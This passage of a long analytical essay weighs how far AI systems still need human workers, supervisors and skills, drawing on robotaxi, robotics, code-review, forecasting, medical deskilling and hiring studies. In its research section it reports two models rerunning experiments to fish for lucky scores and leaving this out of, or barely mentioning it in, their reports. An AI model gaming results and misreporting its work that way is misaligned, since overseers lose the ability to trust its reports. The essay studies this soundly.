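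They also still rely on people in two ways. Remote assistants answer a car's queries about confusing situations, such as a blocked street. In the same month Waymo told a US senator that about 70 of them were on duty at any time for around 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. People also shut doors. A car couldn't leave if a passenger left a door open, so in Atlanta Waymo arranged for DoorDash couriers to be offered about $11 to drive over and shut it.

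A courier who shuts the door of a self-driving car is serving almost purely as a body for the AI. The car briefly depends on this help, but the courier gains hardly any leverage, because any passer-by could do it and an automatic door would end the need. The physical jobs that machines still need people to do may each be essential and yet add up to very little work.

Waymo's figures also show that the number of people employed can be a misleading measure of how much AI systems depend on humans. If the fleet grew to 30,000 cars and each assistant on duty could handle 200 of them, the company would need 150 assistants on duty. That is more than twice as many as before, but each car would receive almost 80% less human attention.

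### How far robots have got

Other physical work is changing more slowly. Factories around the world installed 542,000 industrial robots in 2024 and had about 4.7 million in use, according to the International Federation of Robotics, an industry body. Most of these robots repeat a fixed movement in a place designed for them. They have taken over a lot of welding and lifting, but they can't run errands in unfamiliar places, such as collecting a bicycle from a stranger's cellar.

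Humanoid robots are meant to work in places built for people. The research firm Omdia estimated that manufacturers shipped about 13,000 in 2025. Many went to laboratories, demonstrations and training centres, so the number doing paid work was smaller. UBTech, a leading Chinese maker, told the *Financial Times* in early 2026 that its robots were 30% to 50% as productive as people at tasks such as stacking boxes.

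In Davidson and Hadshar's scenario, a robot replaces three workers because it can work around the clock. At 40% of human productivity, a robot on that schedule would do the work of only 1.2 people. At that rate, the 13,000 humanoids shipped in 2025 could replace fewer than 16,000 workers, even if all of them were in use. How soon robots could replace many more depends on how fast their numbers grow and their productivity improves, which can't be determined from a single year's shipments.

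Reliability may matter more than speed. The American company Figure ran humanoid robots at a BMW plant in South Carolina for most of 2025. The robots loaded more than 90,000 metal parts in about 1,250 hours, or 72 an hour, and Figure's target was to place over 99% of them correctly. At exactly 99%, a robot working at that speed makes a mistake every 83 minutes on average, and someone has to be near enough to fix it. At 99.99%, the interval is almost 140 hours, and one person could look after a large hall of robots. Improving reliability from 99% to 99.99% would therefore remove much of the demand for human bodies around robots.

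This trial involved one repetitive task in a controlled place, and the robots predate the AI models of late 2026. Work in a home or a repair shop is harder because every job differs from the last. When asked how far various businesses are from complete replacement, Petersson guessed zero years for a vending-machine company, two for something like Walmart and five for health care. These estimates seem to refer to when AI can make the decisions, since a vending machine still needs somebody to fill it. People would still stack Walmart's shelves until there were enough robots that could do it cheaply.

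The evidence so far favours a long period in which AI systems rely on both human bodies and robots, rather than a clean switch from one to the other. In 2026, software directed warehouse workers, driverless cars carried passengers, and people filmed themselves folding towels to help train robots. Driving on mapped city streets has come a long way towards automation, but no existing robot could do all of a bicycle mechanic's job. AI systems may therefore stop needing different workers at very different times, which would make it harder for those workers to act together while they still can.

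### What to measure

The number of profiles on RentAHuman says almost nothing about whether AI systems need people, because registering is free and most of those who register may never get a job. The following measurements would be more useful:

| Measurement | The body role is growing if it | The body role is shrinking if it |
|---|---|---|
| Paid, completed tasks that an agent chose without a person's approval | Rises faster than the number of agents in use | Stays tiny although agents control more money |
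| Pay for those tasks, compared with similar work for human customers | Rises, because agents compete for workers | Falls towards the cost of a robot |
| Output per worker under AI direction, compared with similar workplaces | Rises, which would make directing people worth more | Stays level while robots improve |
| Human minutes per robotaxi ride or robot working hour | Stays level while fleets expand | Falls faster than fleets expand |
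| Hours a robot works before a person has to step in | Stops improving | Rises from hours to weeks |
| New footage needed to teach a robot one more task | Stays high | Falls sharply |

The third row would also test Davidson and Hadshar's estimate that AI direction could raise physical output about tenfold. Andon Market has not yet shown any gain, but one unprofitable gift shop is a poor test. A chain with hundreds of similar branches could run a much better one by giving half of them an AI manager and comparing the results.

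None of these figures would show how much control workers have, which depends on whether a refusal changes anything and what happens to the worker afterwards. A 1% refusal rate could mean that an employer's instructions are sensible or that it dismisses anyone who objects.

The first row should be the easiest to fill in. The listings that Mehta and Deshkumar collected already recorded the channel each task came through, and RentAHuman must know which payments it released. If it published the two together every month, outsiders could see how much paid work came through its software channels, though they would still have to guess how often a person had told the agent what to ask for.

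## Whether human supervisors still improve the result

A supervisor's contribution is harder to see than a mended bicycle, because most of the agent's work might have been fine without her. To measure it, the employer has to compare what the agent achieves alone with what the agent and the supervisor achieve together. If better results are all the employer wants, hiring her makes sense only when the improvement is worth more than she costs.

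Studies of AI at work often instead compare people who have AI with people who don't. Ju and Aral (2025), in *Collaborating with AI Agents*, randomly assigned 2,234 people to make advertisements for a think tank with either another person or an AI agent. The teams with an agent made 50% more advertisements per worker and wrote better text. This is a good reason to give copywriters an agent, but because every team included a person, the experiment can't show whether the agent would have done as well alone.

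### A supervisor who is sometimes wrong

Suppose the company with 300 bicycle shops gets 5,000 refund claims a month, and an agent accepts or refuses each one. A mistake in either direction costs €50. A supervisor reviews every decision for €5,000 a month. She catches 60% of the agent's mistakes, but she also wrongly overrules 2% of its correct decisions. The outcome depends on how good the agent is:

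| Agent's mistakes | Mistakes she corrects | Correct decisions she overrules | Mistakes left | Value of her review | Value minus her pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 (10%) | 300 | 90 | 290 | €10,500 | €5,500 |
| 250 (5%) | 150 | 95 | 195 | €2,750 | −€2,250 |
| 100 (2%) | 60 | 98 | 138 | −€1,900 | −€6,900 |

She is equally skilled in all three rows. When the agent is wrong 5% of the time, she still improves the decisions, but the improvement is worth less than her pay. When it is wrong 2% of the time, she makes them worse, so the company would do better without her even if she worked for free. At that error rate, the agent makes so many correct decisions that overruling a few of them does more harm than her corrections do good.

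In general, she improves the result only when e × c is greater than (1 − e) × f, where e is the agent's error rate, c is the share of its mistakes she catches, and f is the share of its correct decisions she overrules. With these numbers, she covers her pay while the agent's error rate is above about 6.5%, and she makes the result worse when it is below 3.2%. In practice, c would probably fall as the agent improved, because the remaining mistakes would be harder to spot.

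She could do better by reviewing fewer claims. Suppose the agent in the last row can pick out 475 doubtful claims that include 75 of its 100 mistakes. She corrects 45 of those mistakes and wrongly overrules 8 of the 400 correct claims. Her review is worth €1,850 and costs €475 of her time. Human supervision passes the test again, and it takes about 15 hours a month instead of 160.

### What chess and older experiments found

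In 2005 an online chess tournament allowed any combination of people and computers. Two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won it using three computers, beating grandmasters who also had computers. Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, credited their skill at directing the machines. But chess programs kept improving, and within about a decade it was hard to show that a person added anything to the best of them. In correspondence chess, where players may consult programs for days over a single move, nearly all top-level games now end in draws.

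Chess is unusually unfavorable to human supervisors because nobody has to decide what counts as winning. The broadest evidence from other tasks is *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, which combined 106 experiments from 2020 to mid-2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

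When people were better than the AI at a task, the two together tended to beat either alone, but when the AI was better, adding a person tended to make the result worse than the AI's own. In one experiment on identifying birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. In another, on detecting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. People who are good at a task seem to be better at knowing when to trust the AI.

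AI has since overtaken people at many more tasks, so by this pattern supervisors should have become less useful. But in most of the experiments the task was a single decision, such as whether a review was fake. The few that involved creating text or images had more encouraging results, and agents now do long projects in which a person can correct them partway through. The 2024 average is therefore a poor guide to how much a person helps by supervising an agent for a week.

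### Software

Programming has a formal supervision step, in which a colleague usually reviews a proposed change, called a pull request, before it becomes part of the shared code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a company whose technology chief told staff in June 2025 to double their output with AI. By April 2026 the average developer was submitting about twice as many changes, and the company labelled about 90% of all changes as written by AI.

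The number of changes tripled, while the number of reviewers grew by only half. People reviewed 68% of changes, down from 89%, and the share on which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from 39% to 21%. AI reviewers covered 84% of changes, up from 19%. The share of changes that undid earlier ones did not rise. It should have risen if human reviewers had been catching many serious mistakes that AI reviewers miss, because more bad code would have got through.

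This suggests that much of the human review had added little, or that AI had replaced it adequately. But the measure is crude, because developers undo a change only if somebody notices the fault, and He and colleagues could not observe outages or code that will be hard to maintain in three years. People also had not stopped supervising. The number of changes with a written human comment grew by about two-thirds, even though their share nearly halved, because the total number of changes had tripled.

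Human reviewers kept reviewing most code changes but commented less on them. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers code from 224 organisations. People reviewed about 80% of the changes that showed no sign of AI, and the rate for AI-assisted changes was typically about 8 percentage points lower. By June 2026, human comments per thousand lines of code had fallen to 36% of their early-2024 level for AI-assisted changes and to 46% for the others. Reviewers may have found less to criticise, or read less carefully.

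Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI tools raised coding activity by up to 180% but releases by only 30%, and downloads did not keep pace either, according to MIT Sloan. Slow human checking could be part of the reason, but so could testing, disagreements about what to build, and code that nobody needed. The finding shows that something other than writing code limits output, but not that supervisors make the software better.

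Supervision can also use up the time that an agent saves. In *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025) recorded 48 professionals doing 16 computer tasks, including writing, design and data analysis. Those who used AI within their usual way of working were 24.3% faster, but those who handed work over to it were 17.7% slower, largely because they had to check and debug the results. The agents on their own were at least 88% faster than people and over 90% cheaper, but their work was worse and they sometimes made up data. Newer agents need less correcting, but a person still has to read their work to find out whether it needs any.

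### Research

In research, human checking still prevents expensive mistakes. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI asked two models to invent a method for training AI. The target was a recent human invention that neither model had seen. Each model could run experiments costing thousands of dollars. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, after adjusting for how much its method slowed training, and Claude Fable 5 achieved no real improvement.

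Both models' reports made the results look better than they were. The models had rerun nearly identical experiments to get a good score by luck, and Fable 5 had written in its working notes that some reruns were "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Fable 5 mentioned the reruns only in passing in its report, and Sol left them out. A company that trusted the reports might have adopted a useless method. A supervisor who read the records would easily have been worth her wage, though another AI system might also have caught the reruns, since the models had written down what they were doing.

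Humans may keep the job of choosing what to work on for longer. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested how well models could pick the better of two AI safety research proposals, using 92 pairs on which experienced researchers had strong views. The best model, Fable 5, agreed with the researchers' choices 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although they were among the best models on general tests of AI agents.

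But the researchers' choices also serve as the correct answers, and nobody knows whether the proposals they preferred would have led to better research. Researchers initially agreed with each other only 53% of the time. Agreement reached 77% after Baig and colleagues let them discuss the proposals, kept only the judgements they felt strongly about and dropped the close calls. The models had no such discussion, and a reader of *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong doubted that either the researchers or the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. A supervisor choosing alone might therefore add much less than the 17-point gap suggests.

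People seem to add least when a score defines success. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents reduce ten faults in small models, such as deception and flattery, which public tests can measure. The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers, and starting from human ideas did not improve the agents' results. This is close to a direct test of whether a human supervisor improves the result.

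Most jobs mix measurable work with work that somebody has to judge. Epoch AI tested AI models on its own staff's tasks, including graphic design and research planning, and the best models met 65% of the requirements on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). A person can still add a lot, at least until that score gets much higher.

The number of decisions people make is a poor measure of what they add. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* (2026) reports that, according to Anthropic, people make a single-digit percentage of the decisions about direction in its research. Those few decisions could matter more than all the others if they include which projects to start.

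### Forecasting

Forecasting is easier to score than research because forecasts can be checked against what happened. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) describes a contest run by the forecasting platform Metaculus. On questions from May to August 2026, ten professional forecasters together beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question. That is effectively a tie, because a gap at least this large would appear 94% of the time if the two teams were equally good. A year earlier, the professionals had led by 20 points.

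Good Judgment, which sells predictions by superforecasters (people with outstanding forecasting records), disputes in *Not So Fast* that AI has caught up with them. It says models have not matched them in its client work, though the sample is small. It also cites Metaculus's past reports that professionals led "by a large margin". That was true in 2025, but the lead had shrunk to 1.25 points by spring 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* draws the conclusion in its title from a different set of questions.

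These contests put people against machines, so they don't show what the two could do together. Even when they tie, combining their forecasts could help if they make different mistakes. When two forecasters are equally accurate and their errors are unrelated, averaging their forecasts halves the expected squared error. If their errors have a correlation of 0.8, averaging removes only a tenth of it. People and models that rely on the same news probably make many of the same mistakes, but four of the ten professionals still outscored every individual AI system in the summer contest. Even a one-tenth reduction in error could justify paying professionals for a decision worth millions, though it would not for most everyday forecasts.

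Averaging also differs from supervising, because a supervisor who sees the model's forecast first may adopt it, leaving no independent opinion to average.

### Medicine

In a randomised trial published in 2025, *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, Ethan Goh and colleagues gave 92 doctors five written cases and asked how they would manage each patient. Doctors who could use GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher than doctors with only their usual resources. But GPT-4 alone scored within one point of the doctors who could use it, with a margin of error of about eight points either way. In a 2024 diagnosis trial by many of the same researchers, GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than doctors without it, while doctors who could use it scored only slightly higher than those without it.

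The margin of error in the 2025 trial is wide enough to include a real benefit from the doctors, and nobody had trained them to supervise the model. GPT-4 is also old, and a current model would probably do better on the same cases. The bigger limitation is that the trial used written cases, so somebody had already examined the patient, noticed what mattered and left out the rest. A doctor at the bedside can press on an abdomen or see that a patient is hiding how much he drinks. She improves the result because she has information the AI system lacks, while a doctor who rereads the same notes may add very little.

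The economist Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues found in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023) that radiologists made poor use of AI predictions, so it was usually best to give a scan either to the radiologist or to the software, and rarely to both. Radiologists would then keep reading the scans they read best, but they would work independently instead of supervising the software.

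### Supervisors who are there to sign

Even if a human supervisor doesn't improve results, a company may keep one because the law requires a person to answer for decisions, or because the people affected would refuse to accept a decision that no human made. If a patient dies, the family needs someone to sue. A man sent to prison may want a judge to have heard him, even if software would have given him the same sentence.

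These are good reasons to involve people, because they can make a company more careful and give someone a chance to object. But the company can often satisfy them with the supervisor's signature or presence, even if she changes nothing. In the refund example, suppose a law requires a person to approve all 5,000 decisions. When the agent is wrong 2% of the time, the company loses €1,900 a month if she reviews them carefully and nothing if she approves everything. Approving everything is also much faster. The better the agent becomes, the more the company gains from a supervisor who never intervenes.

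She would keep her job and salary, but she might also take the blame for failures she had little power to prevent. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. Here, the person absorbs blame that would otherwise fall on the system's owner.

European data protection law tries to rule out token supervision. It gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to important decisions made solely by machines. Regulators say in their guidance that a token gesture doesn't count as human involvement, and that the supervisor must have the authority and competence to change the decision. This is the right standard, but it is hard to enforce from outside, because a supervisor who checks an excellent agent's decisions and agrees with them looks just like one who approves them without reading.

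### How to tell whether the role is ending

The share of work that people review can fall while supervisors are still useful. The software company cut its review rate because people couldn't keep up, and it might have done so even if each review had been valuable. The number of people employed as supervisors doesn't show whether they're useful either, since many could be employed only to sign off on the work.

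A company could test whether human review still helps by skipping it for a random sample of its agents' work and comparing later failures. Suppose 1% of software changes cause a serious fault with human review and 2% without it. The company would need about 2,300 changes in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The company that He and colleagues studied averaged 7,000 changes a month, so it could collect enough in less than a month and then wait for faults to appear. Some faults would take longer to appear, and these are also the most expensive to check for in Catalini and colleagues' model. Hospitals couldn't safely skip review of dangerous decisions, but they could have doctors review past cases whose outcomes are known.

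The supervisor role would be ending if human review in such experiments improved results less with each generation of models, until the improvement was worth less than the reviewer's wage in one field after another. The experiments should compare human review with the best available AI checkers, not with an unchecked agent, and should include work where supervisors see only the doubtful cases. If human review made results worse even in those cases, better pay or closer attention wouldn't save the job. Some of the decline could come from supervisors getting worse through lack of practice, so the experiments should also include people who still regularly do the work themselves.

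## Whether working through AI erodes skill and judgement

Human supervisors can stop adding value because the agents improve or because their own skills decline. In 1983, Bainbridge described how operators of automated systems lose their skills, and Mitchell and colleagues expect the same to happen to people who approve agents' actions. Researchers have only recently begun to test this on people who work with AI.

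The bicycle-shop owner could once read a balance sheet and now can't. A trainee who joins her next month may never learn to. The owner's accountant can still read one but approves whatever the agent sends, because it is usually right. All three would miss the same mistake in the accounts, but for different reasons, and each reason takes different evidence to show. Showing that the owner lost a skill requires testing her without AI before and after she gets used to it. Showing that AI stops trainees from learning requires teaching some with it and some without it, then testing them all unaided. If the accountant has only stopped paying attention, her performance should recover soon after the agent is gone.

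### Doctors on the days without AI

In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the large bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Newer equipment includes an AI system that marks suspicious spots on the screen. Four Polish clinics introduced such a system in late 2021 and used it on some days but not others. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the system was introduced with those done without AI in the three months after.

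The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. When working without AI, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before their clinics introduced AI and in 22.4% afterwards. The drop was 6 percentage points, with a margin of error from 1.6 to 10.5 points, and it remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

But every clinic in the study got the AI system, so there was no comparison group. Poland also suspended its colonoscopy screening programme at the same time, in January 2022, and the clinics used the free capacity to see people from their waiting lists. They did 795 colonoscopies in the first period and 1,382 in the second. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully, or the new patients may have had fewer adenomas. The study had no data on how long the doctors spent looking, which might have helped to separate these explanations.

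The results from the days with AI are also puzzling, because trials usually find that AI raises detection. On those days the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, below the 28.4% they had found before they had any AI, although that difference could be chance. Either the doctors had lost so much skill in three months that the AI couldn't make up for it, or something unrelated to AI had lowered detection on all days. The number of advanced adenomas, the kind most likely to become cancer, hardly changed.

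*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found no other study with direct evidence of doctors losing skill. A Norwegian trial has since looked for it and not found it. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after they gave it up. They counted how often the doctors found a polyp, or growth, of at least 5 mm:

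| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it, and neither group was significantly worse afterwards than before. Pedersen and colleagues suggest this may differ from the Polish result because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. The effect may therefore fade once doctors stop using AI. In that case, the Polish doctors still had the skill but had come to rely on AI. That would be good news for the profession, but it wouldn't help patients whose doctors aren't looking closely now.

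The Norwegian trial does not rule out a real loss, however. Its margins of error include a fall of about five percentage points in either group, almost as large as the Polish one. It also excluded polyps smaller than 5 mm, so it could have missed a decline in spotting those. The less experienced doctors gained well over a year of practice during the trial and would probably have improved without AI, so AI might have slowed their learning without lowering their scores. In a three-year study, Okumura and colleagues found that doctors' unassisted detection did not decline after they got AI. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, called this "a reassuring signal". Pedersen and colleagues point out that gains from three years of ordinary practice could have masked a loss there too.

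### Programmers learning something new

The evidence that AI can stop people from learning is stronger, because it comes from a randomised experiment. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to write two short programs with Trio, a library of ready-made code that none of them had used before. Half had an AI assistant that could write complete solutions if asked. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

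The programmers with AI scored 4.15 points lower on a 27-point quiz. (The paper gives this as 17%, though 4.15 out of 27 is closer to 15%.) They weren't significantly faster either, partly because some spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant. The gap in scores was widest on debugging (finding and fixing errors in code), which a supervisor needs to do when an agent's code fails. The typical programmer without AI ran into three errors and had to work out their causes, while the typical programmer with AI ran into one.

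Shen and Tamkin, whose work was part of an Anthropic research programme, watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users into six groups:

| How they used the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions until they understood it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
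| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Started with questions, then handed over the work | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it check and fix their code again and again | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

The twelve people in the top three rows averaged 69% on the quiz, probably no worse than the programmers without AI. The twelve in the bottom three rows averaged 33%. Those who had the assistant write everything finished three and a half minutes sooner than the average programmer without AI, a small gain given how little they learned. Typing the assistant's code by hand instead of pasting it did not noticeably change scores, so learning seems to depend on thinking about the code.

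Asking the assistant for explanations may protect learning, but the programmers chose for themselves how to use it. Those who like to understand things might have done well on the quiz however they worked. Testing this would require assigning programmers at random to ask for explanations, with more than two or three people in each group.

The experiment was also short. The programmers took the quiz straight after the task, had been told to work as fast as they could, and had no job that depended on knowing Trio. Shen and Tamkin think coding agents would harm learning more than their chat assistant did, because people do even less when using them. This is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it. They cite similar results from other research, including a study in which consultants without technical training did data analysis well with AI but could not keep doing so without it.

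AI doesn't always get in the way of learning a job. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared the later, independent work of six doctors and found better results among those who had trained with AI. Six doctors are far too few to settle anything, but the result might be real, because a system that draws a box around a polyp shows the trainee what to look for and leaves the rest of the procedure to her, whereas the programmers' assistant could do the whole task.

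### Asking AI what to do

Judgement is harder to test than debugging because there is often no right answer. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) instead searched 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude for ones in which people might be letting the AI judge for them, using software that keeps the texts private. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic, and the other two also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*.

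They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements aren't really her own, or her actions don't fit her values. Take a woman deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An assistant might wrongly convince her that the forest is worthless scrub. It might pressure her into ranking jobs above wildlife. Or she might understand the facts and know what she values but, because she is busy, send the council a letter written by the assistant that argues for something she doesn't believe.

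Sharma and colleagues mostly measured disempowerment *potential*, the risk that a conversation would disempower the user, because a single transcript rarely shows what someone believes or does afterwards. Even the most common kind of severe case, in which the assistant could seriously distort someone's view of reality, occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. The rates were much higher in conversations about relationships and lifestyle. Some people repeatedly asked what to write to a romantic partner and seemed to send the assistant's messages word for word, even following its advice to wait three or four hours before replying. Some later regretted sending such messages, saying "it wasn't me".

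Even at a rate of one in 2,000, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have 50,000 severe cases daily. But friends, horoscopes and self-help books also tell people what to do, and the study doesn't compare what these people did with what they would have done without Claude.

Among conversations that users chose to rate, those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential got a thumbs-up more often than average. Developers who train models on such ratings could therefore unintentionally make the problem worse. Mitchell and colleagues have a similar concern about approvals from tired supervisors. The share of rated conversations with at least moderate potential also appeared to rise between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues don't know why. Different people may have started leaving ratings, or people may have come to trust AI more.

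This shows how someone could hold a supervisor's job and contribute almost nothing of her own, but it doesn't show that people are losing the ability to judge. The woman with the forest could still write her own letter. Sharma and colleagues expect workers to compete with human-AI teams before they compete with AI alone. If the people in those teams pass on the AI's judgements as their own, work could drift away from what people want even while a person signs everything.

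### The juniors nobody hired

People learn most jobs by doing them, so those who aren't hired miss out on the practice. This is the first half of the Missing Junior Loop. In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and the group RAISE US published *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*, a report on office careers. The report, as summarised in *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026), finds that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if employment had kept growing as it did before the pandemic. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. Most of the gap comes from companies not hiring people, rather than laying them off.

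The report doesn't establish that AI is the cause, as its researchers acknowledge. Interest rates rose sharply after the pandemic, and many companies had overhired during it. The size of the gap also depends on which past trend one extends. In *Three Million Missing Jobs*, the Burning Glass Institute's own chief economist, Levanon, extended the growth of 2015 to 2019 for a similar group of industries and got a gap twice as large.

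Employment in the main white-collar industries peaked in November 2022, according to Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026). OpenAI released ChatGPT on the last day of that month, so companies replacing staff with chatbots can't have caused the growth to stop. AI could still have kept hiring low since then. Output in these industries kept growing as employment shrank, which fits that explanation but would also fit if companies simply did without staff they had never needed.

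Better evidence comes from comparing workers within the same companies. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025), the source of the 16% relative fall in young people's employment that Catalini and colleagues cite, does this with American payroll records. It adjusts for changes affecting each company as a whole, so higher interest rates that hurt an entire company can't easily explain the fall. The losses were concentrated in occupations where AI does the work itself instead of helping people do it, and experienced workers' employment stayed stable. A company short of money might still cut junior office jobs first, but this study is the strongest evidence that AI is part of the cause.

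Studies of new graduates have found mixed results. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, finds that initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13% among graduates whose subjects were most exposed to AI, partly because they moved into lower-paying industries. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no significant rise in recent graduates' unemployment in the summer of 2026, compared with older graduates or with young people who had no degree. These findings can both be right, because Fairlie and Wu looked at graduates of all subjects, and an accounting graduate who takes a job in a café counts as employed even though she isn't learning to audit.

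So far the loss of junior posts looks too small to leave a profession without experts. In industries that use AI heavily, the entry-level share of job advertisements was 3% to 8% below its recent average in the year to June 2026. Suppose an accounting firm hires 100 trainees a year, of whom 20 eventually become senior reviewers. If it hires 92 instead, it would end up with about 18, and could close the gap by persuading two more people to stay. The firm has more reason to worry about what the trainees learn on the job. If agents do the simple bookkeeping and the trainees learn as little as the programmers who handed everything over to AI, even a full intake could produce too few competent reviewers, and this shortage wouldn't appear in hiring figures.

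### Skills people can do without

People have always dropped skills when machines made them unnecessary, usually without regret. Few drivers could shoe a horse, and hardly anyone can work out a square root by hand. Sharma and colleagues take the same view of sailors who can no longer steer by the stars because they have GPS. Those sailors have lost a skill, but they still get where they want to go. Krook fears a different kind of loss, that people will forget how to decide things for themselves.

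This reply is right about most skills, including some whose loss sounds alarming. Suppose doctors find adenomas in 28% of patients before they have AI, in 34% when they use it, and in 22% when they work without it after coming to depend on it. Patients still gain overall as long as the AI is running more than half the time. If it runs on 19 days out of 20, the doctors find adenomas in 33.4% of patients, and few patients would want to give up that improvement to preserve their doctor's unaided skill.

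But the calculation holds only if the AI keeps working as well as it does now. Suppose a software update makes it miss flat growths. A doctor who still searches the whole screen would notice that she keeps finding growths the AI hasn't marked, but if doctors look only where a box appears, nobody would discover the fault until some patients developed cancer years later. The reply fails here because the lost skill is the one needed to check the AI. GPS errors are easier to notice, because a driver who is directed into a field can see that the route is wrong.

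Losing a skill also matters when people may need it to replace the machine. The US Naval Academy stopped teaching navigation by the stars, then brought it back in 2015, partly because an enemy might disable GPS. The navy needs only enough sailors with the skill to bring its ships home. Many skills are like this, so a country could preserve them fairly cheaply by paying a small number of people to practise. It would need more people where a failure could affect many places at once. If every small business relied on the same accounting agent and it stopped working, a few hundred accountants could not do all the work.

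Specialists can preserve a skill such as navigation for people who never learn it, but not those people's judgement about their own lives. No specialist can know on a woman's behalf whether she cares more about the forest or the jobs.

### A study that would settle it

Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials, in which each doctor works for a period with AI and a period without it, in random order. Shen and Tamkin want studies that follow new workers inside real companies for months or years. A good long-term study could combine these. It would assign several hundred trainees, in professions such as accounting, radiology and programming, to one of three ways of working for about three years:

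| Group | How they work | What the comparison would show |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | Do the job unaided | How much people learn anyway |
| Ordinary AI | Use it however they like | Whether AI slows learning |
| AI with practice | Use it, but do one day's work a week unaided | Whether practice is enough to prevent the harm |

Every few months, all participants would do a day's work without AI and check a batch of AI output containing errors the researchers had planted. The second test matters more for supervisors, since someone could be slow at doing the work and still be good at spotting errors. At the end, everyone would work without AI for two months. If the AI users caught up within days, they had only been relying on AI, but if they were still behind after two months, they had missed something that takes longer to learn. Experienced staff already have skills they could lose, so they would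 need a separate trial with the same tests.

Such a study would have to be much larger than those so far, because doctors differ widely in how often they find polyps. Before they had AI, the share of patients in whom the experienced Norwegian doctors found larger polyps ranged from 12% to 37%, depending on the doctor. If we assume moderate differences between doctors and 50 test colonoscopies each, a simple comparison of two groups would need about 57 doctors per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall as large as the one in the Polish study, which had 19 doctors in total.

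The hardest part of a long trial may be keeping one group away from AI. In Shen and Tamkin's early pilot studies, 25% to 35% of the programmers told not to use AI used it anyway, in tasks that lasted about an hour. Few trainees would avoid AI for three years, and few employers would ask them to. It would be easier to compare ordinary AI use with AI use plus a weekly day of unaided work, and employers could act on the result.

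## Whether political influence depends on being economically needed

People could keep all their skills and still lose influence if nobody depended on them any more. *Gradual Disempowerment* and the intelligence curse both rest on the premise that states look after citizens because they need their work, taxes and military service. Duvenaud told Rob Wiblin in an 80,000 Hours interview that Western states have treated people well for two or three centuries "because they've needed us". The opposing view is that people's influence now rests on votes, courts and habits, which would last after states stopped needing people, even if that need created them.

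Every country so far has needed the work of at least some of its people, so the evidence is indirect. It comes from governments funded by oil, the history of voting rights, and people who no longer work.

### Governments that live on oil

A rentier state gets much of its revenue from outsiders who pay for a resource, usually oil, instead of from taxes on its own people. Scholars of the Middle East developed the idea and summed it up as "no representation without taxation". A king with oil revenue doesn't have to bargain with taxpayers, who might otherwise demand a parliament in return for their taxes.

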